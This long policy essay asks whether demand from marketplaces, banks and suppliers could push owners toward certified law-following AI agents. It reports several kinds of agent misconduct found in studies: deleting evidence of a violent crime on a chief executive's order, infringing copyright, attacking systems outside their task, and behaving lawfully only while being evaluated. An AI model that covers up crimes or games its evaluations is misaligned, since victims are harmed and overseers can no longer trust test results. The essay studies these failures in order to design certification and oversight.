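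Websites can admit a known visitor more easily if its operator gives them a way to verify it. Amazon publishes the names of its web crawlers and, for its main one, Amazonbot, a list of network addresses. A website that wants Amazonbot can put it on an allow-list and turn away any visitor that uses the name from a different address. With Web Bot Auth, the website checks a signature instead of an address. A card network's directory could give shops a ready-made allow-list.

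Websites can use an agent's name to refuse it as well as to admit it. Amazon refuses Google's shopping agent by name, while Muse, which gave no name, could shop at Amazon until Amazon detected it. For an owner who wants to buy from Amazon, an agent that admits it is one has therefore been less useful, at least for a while, than one that passes for a person.

A certified agent could face the same disadvantage. An agent whose certificate covered contract law would stay out of Amazon's store when Amazon asked, because its owner had accepted terms that forbid the visit. A certificate limited to the laws that the draft of *Law-Following AI* puts first, such as criminal law, might allow the visit.

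### Why marketplaces refuse agents

When Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that the agent did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Amazon also alleged that Muse had scraped account data.

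The objection about login details concerns security. Meta says it keeps passwords in secure storage where Muse can use them without seeing them. An auditor could check this, and a certificate of secure handling might then settle the objection, whether or not the agent follows other laws.

These objections to Muse did not include payment fraud, although agents can make fraud harder to detect. Legal exposure matters more to the banks that already block outside agents. Certifying that an agent follows the law would not settle who is responsible for what it does, though certifiers could also require a named responsible person for each agent.

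Advertising gives Amazon a motive to turn away even agents certified to follow the law. Perplexity argued that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its adverts, as The Indian Express reported in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. This explanation serves Perplexity's interests, but it is plausible because Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*.

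Advertising revenue could lead a marketplace to refuse even perfectly honest agents. Suppose, for illustration, that a marketplace earns $8 from each order a person places, including $3 from adverts she sees along the way, but only $5 from the same order placed by an agent. If it refuses 100 such agents, it loses $500, which it recovers if at least 63 of the shoppers come back and buy in person. TechCentral.ie expects the blocking of outside agents to have little effect on Amazon's total sales, because consumers still rarely shop through agents.

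Control of customer data is a related motive. A company whose agent does the shopping learns what people look for and choose. Meta has disclosed that people's use of Muse can influence the adverts they see, so an order placed through Muse could help Meta compete with Amazon for advertisers. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for agents, told Digiday that Amazon wants to be the internet's "front door" and not its "back end".

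Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools, so it would gain from keeping rivals out even if its security concerns were sincere. It is hard to know how much each motive contributed. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that outside shopping applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". On that view, a marketplace may refuse any agent, however safe or lawful it is.

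| Refusal | What the business objected to | Would a certificate of law-following have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Perplexity's Comet | No disclosure; security; a worse shopping experience | Probably not: Amazon had barred Perplexity's AI products before Comet's release |
| Amazon and Meta's Muse | No disclosure; stored login details; scraping | Probably not: Amazon wanted Meta to remove it from Muse altogether |
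| Amazon's robots.txt | 99 agents, listed by name | No: the file takes no account of how an agent behaves |
| eBay's user agreement | Orders without human review | No: an agent needs a human reviewer or eBay's permission |
| Banks that block all outside agents | Unclear legal responsibility, among other risks | No, as long as the block covers every agent |

None of these refusals is evidence of demand for law-following agents. Such agents would partly address some of the objections, since they would be less likely to misuse login details or copy data without permission. A marketplace that cared only about such conduct might accept a certificate, but Amazon's behaviour so far suggests that it has other concerns too.

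### A model of who should control access

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a user may let an agent operate her account. A delegation right, in their definition, lets an account holder authorise an agent to do what she could already do herself. She can withdraw it at any time. It does not turn the agent into a new account holder, and it does not allow the agent to scrape data or get around security checks. They compare three arrangements:

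- Under Platform Control, the platform may exclude any agent.
- Under User Control, the user has a protected right to use one.
- Under Certified Delegation, the platform must admit an agent that meets a verifiable standard of risk, and may refuse any other.

In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. For example, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the adaptation is worth little anywhere else. No contract can specify these investments in advance. Once the provider has spent the money, the platform can demand a larger share of the gains and threaten to exclude the agent otherwise, which economists call hold-up. A provider that expects this will invest too little.

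Zhang and Xu divide the gains using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. A party's share therefore depends on what the others could achieve without it, and this differs across the three arrangements.

An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose the agent is worth $60 a year to the user, the provider and the platform together, or $90 if the provider first spends $12 on adapting it. Under Platform Control, the user and the provider get nothing without the platform's consent, so the three split the gains equally. The provider would receive $20 without the adaptation and $30 with it. The extra $10 doesn't cover the $12 cost, so the provider doesn't adapt the agent, even though the three together would be $18 better off.

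Under User Control, suppose the user and the provider could obtain two thirds of the value without the platform's cooperation. Adapting the agent now raises the provider's share from $26.67 to $40. This gain of $13.33 is more than the $12, so the provider adapts the agent.

Suppose a careless agent under User Control also causes $15 of harm to other people, which its provider could prevent for $5. A provider that bears none of the harm has no reason to spend the money. Certified Delegation gives it a reason, because only certified agents have protected access. The provider keeps $23 with a certificate ($40 less the $12 and the $5), but only $20 without one, because it is back under Platform Control. Counting the harm to others, the total gain is $73 under Certified Delegation, $63 under User Control and at most $60 under Platform Control.

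The result depends on the share that the user and the provider could obtain without the platform's help. In the example, the provider would not adapt its agent if that share were below 40 per cent, even with protected access. The certifier must also be able to verify the risk, because an inaccurate certificate would allow the harm to return. If platforms could make binding promises of access before providers invested, much of the hold-up problem would disappear.

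Zhang and Xu favour Platform Control where privacy, security or harm to others matters most, and User Control where most of the value comes from what users and agents contribute. Their simulations illustrate how the model behaves and do not estimate the effects of any actual dispute.

In the market argument, a marketplace demands a certificate to protect itself, but in this model a certificate takes away the marketplace's power to refuse the agent. In the example, the platform gets $20 under Platform Control but only $10 under Certified Delegation, so it would not adopt Certified Delegation voluntarily. A legislator, regulator or court would probably have to impose it.

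The standard would also go beyond safety without requiring agents to obey the law in general. It would require revocable authorisation from the user, records that an auditor can inspect, and limits on traffic and data collection. The agent that lied about a student discount could meet all of these requirements. A regulator could add a requirement to obey the law, which would give owners a reason to choose law-following agents whether or not lawbreaking harms the platform.

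### Firms whose agents deal with other agents

A factory may receive the charger firm's order through its own sales agent rather than a website. The Agent2Agent protocol sets out how agents communicate with each other. Each agent can publish an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, provider, web address and skills, and the ways another agent can log in. The factory's card might list quoting prices and accepting orders for power adapters as its agent's skills.

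The provider writes the card and may also sign it. As with other credentials, a valid signature does not prove that its claims are true. The card also has no standard entry for results from tests of whether the agent follows the law.

*Law at the Speed of AI* reaches a similar conclusion about current protocols, including Agent2Agent. These protocols can establish that an agent exists and is technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly gave it legal authority. The paper proposes a registry that links each agent to an identified legal person, and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents.

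The proposed system would do more than check an agent's identity. Software would compare each of the agent's acts, as it happens, with digital rules attached to its registration, and those rules could include the legislation then in force. If this worked, the factory would have some evidence about the current order and would not have to infer the agent's conduct from earlier tests. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

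Contracts between businesses could also create demand for law-following agents. Supplier codes of conduct, which large buyers attach to their purchasing contracts, commonly require suppliers to obey the law, and a supplier remains bound by that promise when it uses an agent. The promise mainly helps the buyer after a breach, by giving it a reason to end the contract and perhaps a claim for damages. A supplier can still use an unconstrained agent as long as nobody catches it.

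A buyer that wanted more could require its suppliers to use agents that have passed a named test, and to share the results. Even a supplier that signed such a clause in good faith might break it. *Law at the Speed of AI* says its authors understand that most organisations now use AI agents without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A supplier could certify the agent that takes orders while an employee in another department uses an untested one to write the safety documents.

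## How an agent's law-following could be certified

A buyer that requires its suppliers to use tested agents needs a test that can tell a law-following agent from an unconstrained one. The marketplaces, banks and shops in the market argument need one too, because they can refuse unconstrained agents only if they can identify them. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents break particular laws, and auditors examine agents for companies that want to buy or insure them. Software could also check each action against the law before the agent carries it out.

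### What a certificate would have to specify

The claim "this agent follows the law" is too broad to test. A certificate for the charger firm's agent, which writes listings and orders stock, would need at least these entries.

| Entry | Example | Why a counterparty needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Product safety, consumer protection and competition law | An agent may obey one law and break another |
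| Jurisdiction | Germany, including the EU law that applies there | A listing that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in the next |
| Version | The model, instructions, tools and safeguards that the certifier tested | A change to any of them can change what the agent does |
| Test | 3,000 trial listings and orders, none of them unlawful | A bare "pass" does not reveal how many errors the certifier allowed |
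| Validity | Six months, or until the law or the version changes | Old results may not describe the current agent |
| Revocation | The certifier's name, and an address for checking whether the certificate still stands | The agent may break the law before the certificate expires |

The version is the hardest entry to keep accurate. A language model chooses its next action based on all the text it has received, including its standing instructions, the owner's latest order and its tools' output. The charger firm could keep the same model but add a sentence to its instructions saying that listings without a safety mark don't sell. The certifier never tested the agent with that sentence, so the result would no longer cover the agent. A new tool can matter just as much. An agent that could only draft listings during the test had no chance to publish a false one, so its result is weak evidence of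 what it will do once it can publish.

For the same reason, the entry should list the agent's safeguards. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked computer systems outside its task. A counterparty reading this result would need to know whether the agent it is dealing with has those safeguards on.

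A certifier could record a hash of the agent's instructions and tool list, and the company that hosts the agent could sign a statement that the running agent matches the hash. Owners who run agents on their own computers would have to sign that statement themselves. The hash would not cover the owner's orders, which are new each time, so the certifier can only test a wide range of orders and hope that the real ones resemble them.

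Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, uses the regulation of investment funds as a model for renewing and revoking certification. A British authorised unit trust can't operate until the Financial Conduct Authority has approved its strategy and risk controls, and the regulator can later suspend it or wind it up. An AI agent under similar rules would need new approval after any material change to its model, abilities or purpose. A private certifier doesn't have a regulator's powers, so it would need a contract that makes the owner report changes. It would also depend on other people to report unlawful acts, which the victims of a secret price-fixing agreement can't do.

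### Tests before deployment

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents respect US copyright when they choose pictures. Eleven models had to find the main picture for a company's website, a design for T-shirts and caps, and an image for an investor presentation. The agents chose from 200 photographs. Half were US National Park Service photographs that anyone may use, and half came from a commercial picture library. The researchers paired the photographs so that free and protected ones looked alike. Only a copyright notice in each file's metadata reliably showed the difference, and the agents had a tool for reading it. Each of the three tasks had a suitable lawful picture.

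Each model did each job 240 times with each of four versions of the request. One didn't mention copyright, one reminded the agent to respect it, one asked the agent to hurry, and one asked the agent to hurry and not to worry about licences. The researchers also gave the jobs to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often some of them chose a protected picture, averaged over the three jobs.

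| | Plain request | Reminder | Hurry | "Don't worry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Half the photographs were protected, so an agent that picked one at random would infringe about half the time. Llama-4-Scout did no better on the plain request. The models completed the job in more than 98 per cent of runs, so a customer who looked only at the finished website would have noticed nothing wrong.

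These figures show that a small change to an agent's instructions can invalidate its certificate. A certifier that tested Claude 4.5 Opus with the reminder in its instructions would record an infringement rate of 11 per cent. If the owner then deleted the reminder, the rate would rise to 38 per cent, even if the owner kept the same model and tools and didn't order anything unlawful.

When told not to worry about licences, all four openly downloadable models infringed more often than when given the plain request, while the other seven infringed less often. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may have prompted those seven to take more care. A certifier could hardly have predicted this difference, so it would have to test unlawful and careless orders separately.

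Changes to tools and files also affected how often agents infringed. Many models infringed substantially more often when the researchers removed the copyright notices, which were the only reliable clue. Adding a web-search tool also raised the rate in several of the tests with a plain request, perhaps because it distracted agents from checking the notice.

To find out why agents infringed, the researchers read the records of 100 infringing runs by three of the models. In about 45 per cent of them, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about a quarter, it read the notice but used the picture anyway, for instance because it assumed that the owner had already bought the rights. The agent knowingly put the user's wishes above the law, as an unconstrained agent would, in only about 10 per cent. Most of the failures look more like carelessness. A test that counts violations does not separate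 careless agents from willing lawbreakers, although a counterparty might want to treat them differently.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow European Union law, using 600 ordinary requests expanded from 60 that people had written or checked. The requests cover data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. Each request is lawful, but the agent could carry it out unlawfully. To invent an example, an agent could send a newsletter to all customers, or only to those who agreed to receive it. Software compares the agent's choice with a list based on the legislation, so no judge has to interpret the choice.

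The seven models acted lawfully in 38.1 per cent (Qwen3 14B) to 55.3 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the runs that counted. These scores are rough. The best one has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and the researchers left out every run in which the model didn't use the required tool, so a model that declined to act because the act was unlawful would get no credit. This exclusion removed about 70 per cent of the runs in the worst-affected area of law.

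Lichkovski and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant law and told it to comply, but its score hardly changed. In the copyright test, a simple reminder cut infringement by more than half for every model. The two tests differ too much for a firm comparison, but a reminder may help most when the agent only has to look up a plain fact, such as a copyright notice.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports a simulated test of 16 models that includes a direct order to cover up a crime, which the other two tests lack. The agent monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to protect the firm's profits and obey its chief executive. The messages show that an employee has found evidence of fraud, has gone to meet the chief executive, and is now trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then writes that the employee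 has been dealt with "permanently" and asks the agent to delete the employee's messages.

Each model faced this scenario ten times, and the agents deleted the messages in 105 of the 160 runs. Seven models deleted them every time and four never did. In 85 of the 105 runs, the model acknowledged the fraud or violence in its reasoning before it obeyed.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages in all ten of its runs. The company's later GPT-5.2 never did, and tried to get help for the employee each time. A certificate that named only the developer would therefore be nearly worthless. Although GPT-5.2 refused to hide a violent crime, it often didn't check a licence, and it chose a protected photograph in 40 per cent of runs when given a plain request. A good result on serious crime therefore can't replace a test on commercial law.

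An agent may also reach a lawful result by unlawful means. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces MAC-Bench, which examines everything an agent does to reach its answer, including whether it checked that it had permission and opened only the data it needed. Its tasks put success and compliance in direct conflict. Such a test could catch an agent that wrote an accurate charger listing after reading a rival's confidential files.

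An agent that commits no violations in a test may still break the law later. As a rule of thumb, if an agent commits no violation in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true violation rate is below 3/*n*. The copyright test's 240 runs per setting could show, at best, that the rate is below 1.25 per cent. The 3,000 clean runs in the example certificate could show that it is below one in 1,000, but only for situations like those in the test.

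The published scores are for models from December 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to how often agents on sale in late 2026 break the law.

### What testing errors mean for a counterparty

A test can pass an unlawful agent or fail a lawful one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are unlawful and every owner applies for a certificate. If a test catches 90 per cent of the unlawful agents and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the lawful ones, it denies certificates to 18 unlawful agents and 49 lawful ones. The table compares this test with two weaker ones that fail the same number of lawful agents.

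| Share of unlawful agents caught | Unlawful among certified agents | Unlawful among uncertified agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 of 933 (0.2%) | 18 of 67 (27%) |
| 50% | 10 of 941 (1.1%) | 10 of 59 (17%) |
| 5% | 19 of 950 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |

The power-bank shop could tolerate unlawful sales of up to 6.25 per cent. It would refuse the uncertified group after either of the better tests. Even a test that caught only four of the 20 would be enough, since 7.5 per cent of the uncertified group would then be unlawful. So a mediocre test can be quite useful to a shop, provided nearly everyone takes it.

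The businesses with the most to lose need a far more accurate certificate than a shop does. Consider a payment company that can tolerate only one unlawful agent in 6,250. About one in 467 agents certified by the best of these tests is still unlawful, so the company would still refuse certified agents. The test would have to catch more than 99 per cent of unlawful agents before the company could rely on it.

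Of the 67 agents that fail the best test, 49 are honest, and their owners will want to try again. A certifier could hardly refuse them, but retakes also help the owners of unlawful agents. If attempts are independent, an agent that passes one time in ten has a 41 per cent chance of passing within five attempts. About 8 of the 20 unlawful agents would then be certified instead of 2, and probably more if their owners adjusted them between attempts. The certifier could limit the number of attempts or list earlier failures on the certificate.

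Certification errors would matter more under the Certified Delegation that Zhang and Xu propose, because platforms would have to admit every certified agent. If an unlawful agent passed certification, a marketplace couldn't turn it away until it could show that the agent didn't meet the standard.

### Agents that behave well only during the test

The 90 per cent in the example assumes that unlawful agents behave during the test as they do at work. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent acts lawfully under evaluation and differently once oversight weakens. She cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) as evidence that capable models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to pass it. Rivasseau also concedes that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. If unlawful agents hid their conduct well enough to fail no more often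 than lawful ones, a certificate would not help distinguish between them, as in the last row of the table.

Even if the agent isn't deceptive, the owner can produce the same result by submitting it for certification with careful instructions and changing them afterwards.

Keeping the questions secret helps a little. Lichkovski and colleagues hold back part of their test so that developers can't train models on it. But an agent that hasn't seen a question may still recognise it as a test question.

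A stronger reply is to test agents at work, without telling them or their owners. A certifier could pose as a rival seller and invite the charger firm's agent to fix prices. Suppose a real agreement would earn the firm €20,000, and agreeing to a fake one would lose it a certificate worth €380,000. If more than one offer in 20 is fake, an unconstrained agent that can't tell the offers apart loses on average by accepting. It would therefore refuse real offers too, at least while the tests continued. But the certifier would need convincing traps for each type of offence, and an outsider can't set one for some offences, such as a crime the owner orders in private.

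### Audits with an insurer behind them

An auditor can also check what a behavioural test leaves out, such as who may change an agent's instructions. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup, introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it links to insurance. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor examines the applicant's policies and technical controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, with further tests each quarter.

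Some of these checks reduce unlawful conduct, since an agent that doesn't leak personal data is less likely to break privacy law. But the standard isn't designed to establish that an agent would refuse an unlawful order from its owner. Those who rely on it are mainly companies considering buying an agent and insurers pricing a policy, and they want to know whether the agent will cause them losses. The factory that deals with the charger firm's agent wants to know instead whether the agent would cheat on the firm's behalf.

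A common objection to audits is that the company being examined pays the certifier. A strict auditor fails more applicants and can lose their business to a lenient one. In Edelman's 2009 study, sites with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly checks it promised in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle, which is less than $200 per missed check and may well be less than a careful check costs.

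Seals can work better than this. Edelman found that a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements had some positive value. A marketplace or card network could also choose and pay the auditor itself, so that the auditor would have no reason to please the agent's owner.

Insurance is another remedy, because insurers lose money when the agents they cover cause harm. Suppose every certified agent in the example is insured and each unlawful one leads to $50,000 in claims. Claims would then average about $107 per insured agent with the test that catches 90 per cent of unlawful agents, and about $531 with the test that catches half. The insurer would therefore gain by paying up to $424 more per agent for the better test.

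This incentive applies only to losses that lead to a claim. If nobody discovers a price-fixing agreement, it costs the insurer nothing. Insurers also commonly exclude deliberate lawbreaking by the customer, which leaves them little reason to test for it.

Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers would do much to make AI safer. They point to cyber insurance, which many had expected to improve companies' security. Insurers struggled to learn which precautions reduce losses, and often relied on applicants' answers to questionnaires. An AI agent is easier to examine than a company's whole computer system, since an insurer can run it thousands of times before selling a policy. But those runs are useful only if the agent doesn't detect that it is being tested.

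### Checking each act before it happens

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the registry and live checks as part of a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A component outside the agent, which the paper calls a legal interlock, would evaluate each act with legal consequences before the agent performs it, rather than relying on a prediction of how the agent will behave. If the charger firm's agent tried to publish a listing with a safety mark, the system would work as follows.

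1. The firm has already registered the agent.
2. The firm has signed a mandate for the agent, and may have signed a contract with the marketplace that binds both sides' agents. These documents contain a "legal context clause", which identifies the laws that apply to each activity and country.
3. When the agent tries to publish the listing, the interlock confirms that this is still the registered agent.
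4. It selects the provisions that apply to the listing, normally in the version in force at that moment.
5. Where lawyers have paired a provision with a coded rule, software applies the rule, and the same listing always gets the same answer. A person or an AI model that the parties have chosen assesses the listing against the remaining provisions.
6. The interlock allows the listing, denies it, or escalates it to a responsible person. It can also forward the decision to a central system if it lacks information. It records the outcome and the version of each law it applied.

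This would avoid several weaknesses of testing. A change in the law would take effect without a new test, and an agent couldn't behave well only while being tested, because the checks never stop. An AI component in the system may turn an approval into a refusal, but never the reverse. The paper describes such checks as a complement to law-following agents, which would attempt fewer acts that the interlock has to deny.

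Much of the law is too vague to turn into code. For example, nobody can write a rule that identifies every "misleading" statement. The proposed solution is to keep the legal standard in ordinary words and add a narrower coded rule beside it. The charger firm's contract could forbid misleading claims and also block any safety mark unless the file contains the number of a test certificate. The coded rule would prevent one obvious way to mislead without having to define "misleading".

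An agent might respond by leaving out the mark and writing that the charger is "built to the highest European safety standards". Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will tend to look for permitted workarounds like this. Following the spirit of the law would require moral and social judgement, which law-following was supposed to make unnecessary.

Certifiers can avoid part of this problem by testing only clear cases. Hui and colleagues, for example, left out situations where someone could plausibly argue fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. A certificate limited to clear cases would not cover borderline conduct, but it could still cover false safety marks, destroyed evidence and price-fixing, which are among the offences that worry counterparties most.

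False information can cause as much trouble as vague law. If the charger firm's manager forges a test certificate, the file will still contain a certificate number, so the coded rule will allow the listing. Escalation may not help, because the firm could name that same manager as the responsible person. A record of who approved the listing could help a court later, but the false listing would already be online.

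A marketplace can't inspect everything that governs the agent of a firm it deals with. The firm's mandate stays private by default, although the marketplace can confirm that one exists. The marketplace can rely more on the clauses in their shared contract, which its own interlock would also apply. Those clauses would protect the marketplace only against offences it had thought to include, and it has little reason to include offences that harm only third parties.

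Governments have written few laws as computer code so far. Most projects are pilots and cover fixed rules such as tax calculations and eligibility for benefits. A human or AI evaluator would therefore have to judge compliance with many of the laws that matter to the charger firm, and that evaluator would still need testing.

Kereopa-Yorke and Praino (2026) found evidence that outside controls can work in a simpler system for government advice. They placed fixed software checks around four leading models and scored about 12,600 answers, and the checks improved every model. They did not test agents that act on someone's behalf, and they advise against applying the results to such agents.

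No comparable results exist for the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The paper calls its statements that the system would prevent certain failures "design claims", which still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. One open problem is that an interlock could forge or suppress its own records. An owner could also run an agent outside the system, and only counterparties that refuse unregistered agents would stop this. The research team is comparing harms with and without the system in simulations on a supercomputer, but had not published the results by November 2026.

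## Whether owners would give up unconstrained agents

Even if banks, marketplaces and suppliers could reliably recognise a law-following agent, an owner might not switch to one. For the market argument to hold, the owner must also need to deal with counterparties that ask for a certificate (the fourth premise) and be unable to satisfy them while keeping an unconstrained agent for other work (the fifth).

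### The profit from each kind of agent

Let *V* be an owner's annual profit from lawful trade, and *s* the share of that profit earned from counterparties who accept only certified agents. Let *U* be the extra profit from unlawful conduct, after expected fines and damages, and *k* the annual cost of certification.

With an unconstrained agent, the owner loses the share *s* of its lawful profit and gains *U*, so it earns (1 − *s*)*V* + *U*. With a certified agent it earns *V* − *k*. The certified agent is the better choice when

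*sV* > *U* + *k*.

Suppose *V* is $10 million, *U* is $1 million and *k* is $200,000. The owner earns more with the certified agent if *s* exceeds 12 per cent. At 30 per cent, the owner earns $9.8 million with the certified agent and $8 million with the unconstrained one.

The required share is this low because the owner's lawful trade is worth ten times as much as its lawbreaking. A business that earns most of its money from fraud would be harder to persuade. If *V* were $1 million and *U* were $5 million, the owner would keep its unconstrained agent even if every lawful counterparty refused it. Refusal by counterparties therefore puts the most pressure on businesses with a large lawful trade.

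### Running both agents

An owner can also use a certified agent to deal with counterparties and an unconstrained one out of their sight. Let θ be the fraction of *U* that the owner can earn without dealing with any counterparty that asks for a certificate. An unconstrained agent that these counterparties refuse loses the rest of *U*, so it earns only θ*U* in the table. The table uses the figures above, with *s* at 30 per cent and θ at 0.7.

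| Owner's choice | Annual profit | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained agent only | (1 − *s*)*V* + θ*U* | $7.7 million |
| Certified agent only | *V* − *k* | $9.8 million |
| Both | *V* − *k* + θ*U* | $10.5 million |

The pair earns $700,000 more than the certified agent alone, minus the cost of running the second agent. It also earns more than the unconstrained agent alone whenever *sV* is greater than *k*, which here means whenever *s* is above 2 per cent. An owner who can run both will therefore buy a certificate quite early, as soon as refusals would cost it more than the certificate. Its earnings from lawbreaking don't affect that decision, and having the certificate gives it no reason to stop breaking the law.

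The risk of discovery could give the owner a reason to give up the second agent. Suppose half of *V* depends on certification, and counterparties who learn of the second agent refuse to deal with the owner for three years. Discovery would then cost the owner $15 million. If the chance of discovery were above 4.7 per cent a year, the expected loss would exceed the roughly $700,000 a year the owner gains from the second agent, so the owner would give it up. If the refusals lasted only one year, the chance would have to be above 14 per cent.

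### Unlawful acts that need nobody's consent

θ depends on whose cooperation the offence requires. It is high for computer intrusion, because the victim never agrees to deal with the intruder. Hugging Face had no chance to ask for a certificate before OpenAI's agents broke in. It is also high for covert surveillance, because an agent compiling a file on a troublesome journalist can read public pages and buy data from sellers who ask no questions.

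False accounts also have a high θ wherever opening an account is cheap and nobody checks who is behind it, but making money from them can be harder. Chan and colleagues mention a person who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to stream them. The person needed no one's approval to create the accounts, but the money had to come from Spotify, which could have demanded more assurance before paying.

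Fraudulent sales have a low θ. To sell the 4,000 failed chargers with a false safety claim, the charger firm needs a marketplace, buyers and an acquirer, and any of them might insist on a certified agent. But the firm can give that agent a forged test certificate, so θ is still above zero.

Some offences can also raise the profit of lawful trade. If the unconstrained agent steals a rival's price list, the manager can give the certified agent a figure slightly below the rival's prices to bid, without explaining where it came from. The buyer would be dealing with an agent that had done nothing wrong, and would have no evidence of the theft.

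An unconstrained agent does need some suppliers, above all for a model and a computer to run it on. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could verify that a cloud company runs only agents that have passed certain safety standards, but they add that this could be ineffective if many users modify and deploy their own agents. An owner with $700,000 a year at stake can afford to do that. The owner might not even have to modify a model much, judging by how the openly downloadable models in the copyright test responded to careless orders.

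### Certifying every agent an organisation runs

One reply is that counterparties should demand a certificate for the whole organisation. A factory would accept orders from the charger firm only if all of the firm's agents were law-following, including those the factory never deals with. This addresses the fifth premise, since a hidden unconstrained agent would make the certificate false.

A certifier would need a list of the firm's agents, with the tools and accounts each can use and the person responsible for it. It would also need to know about agents that contractors and sister companies run for the firm, or a manager could move an unconstrained agent to one of them. Many firms would be reluctant to share this information, because a list of agents and their tasks can show what a company is researching or planning to buy.

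Many could not produce the list anyway, since employees often use agents without approval. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2026 report by IBM and the Ponemon Institute, which found that 68 per cent of organisations that had suffered a data breach had no AI governance policy or were still writing one.

A certifier could check the agents on the list by reading their logs. In a well-designed log, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter or remove an entry without breaking the chain. But an action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, so an intact chain doesn't show that the log is complete.

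The paper proposes running agents inside software, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, that controls their only connection to the outside world and records each action before allowing it. An auditor would then check whether an agent had any way to bypass the software. This could work well for a firm that wants to find out what its own agents are doing. But a manager who wants to hide an agent can run it on a private laptop or on a server rented in another company's name, where the recording software isn't installed.

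Existing audits also don't establish whether a firm still has unconstrained agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, an auditor can certify a firm's system for managing AI against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or give independent assurance that a particular agent has kept to its mandate. The first audit covers the firm's procedures, and the second covers an agent the firm has presented. To check for other agents, an auditor would have to search the firm's networks, cloud bills and staff devices, and would still miss an agent that someone outside the firm pays for.

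A signed promise might achieve more than an inspection. The factory's contract could require a director to declare that the firm uses no uncertified agents, and could make a false declaration grounds for ending the contract and claiming damages. Employees who knew about a hidden agent would then have a specific false statement to report. In the example above, the chance of discovery only has to exceed about 5 per cent a year. The risk of a disgruntled employee reporting the agent might well be that high in a large firm, but this is less likely where only the manager knows.

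Honest firms would also bear the cost of certifying the whole organisation. If that cost were $800,000 a year instead of $200,000, a firm that had never considered breaking the law would need at least 8 per cent of its trade to depend on the certificate to justify buying it, up from 2 per cent.

### Paying with stablecoins

An owner whose agent can't use the card networks may look for another way to pay, such as x402, a protocol that lets software buy things on the web with stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency. For example, an agent requests a company's credit record from a website. The website replies with a price and the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment and repeats its request. A company called a facilitator then checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and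 pays the ledger's fee.

Researchers can count the payments because the ledger is public. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million payments on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. They totaled about $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each.

Much of this is not trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on one of those blockchains, Base, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced the source of each wallet's money, grouped wallets that appeared to belong together, and checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's group.

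About 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious: the money went back to the same wallet or never left a closed group. Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, nearly all of it in November 2025. Another 64 per cent of payments stayed within a linked group, which could be deliberate inflation or a company's internal bookkeeping. Inflating the count is cheap because the facilitators pay the ledger's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost the facilitators about $356,000.

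Ling and colleagues place the value of truly independent trade over those nine months between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money they could show reached a service they could name, and the upper figure counts everything they couldn't show to be fictitious.

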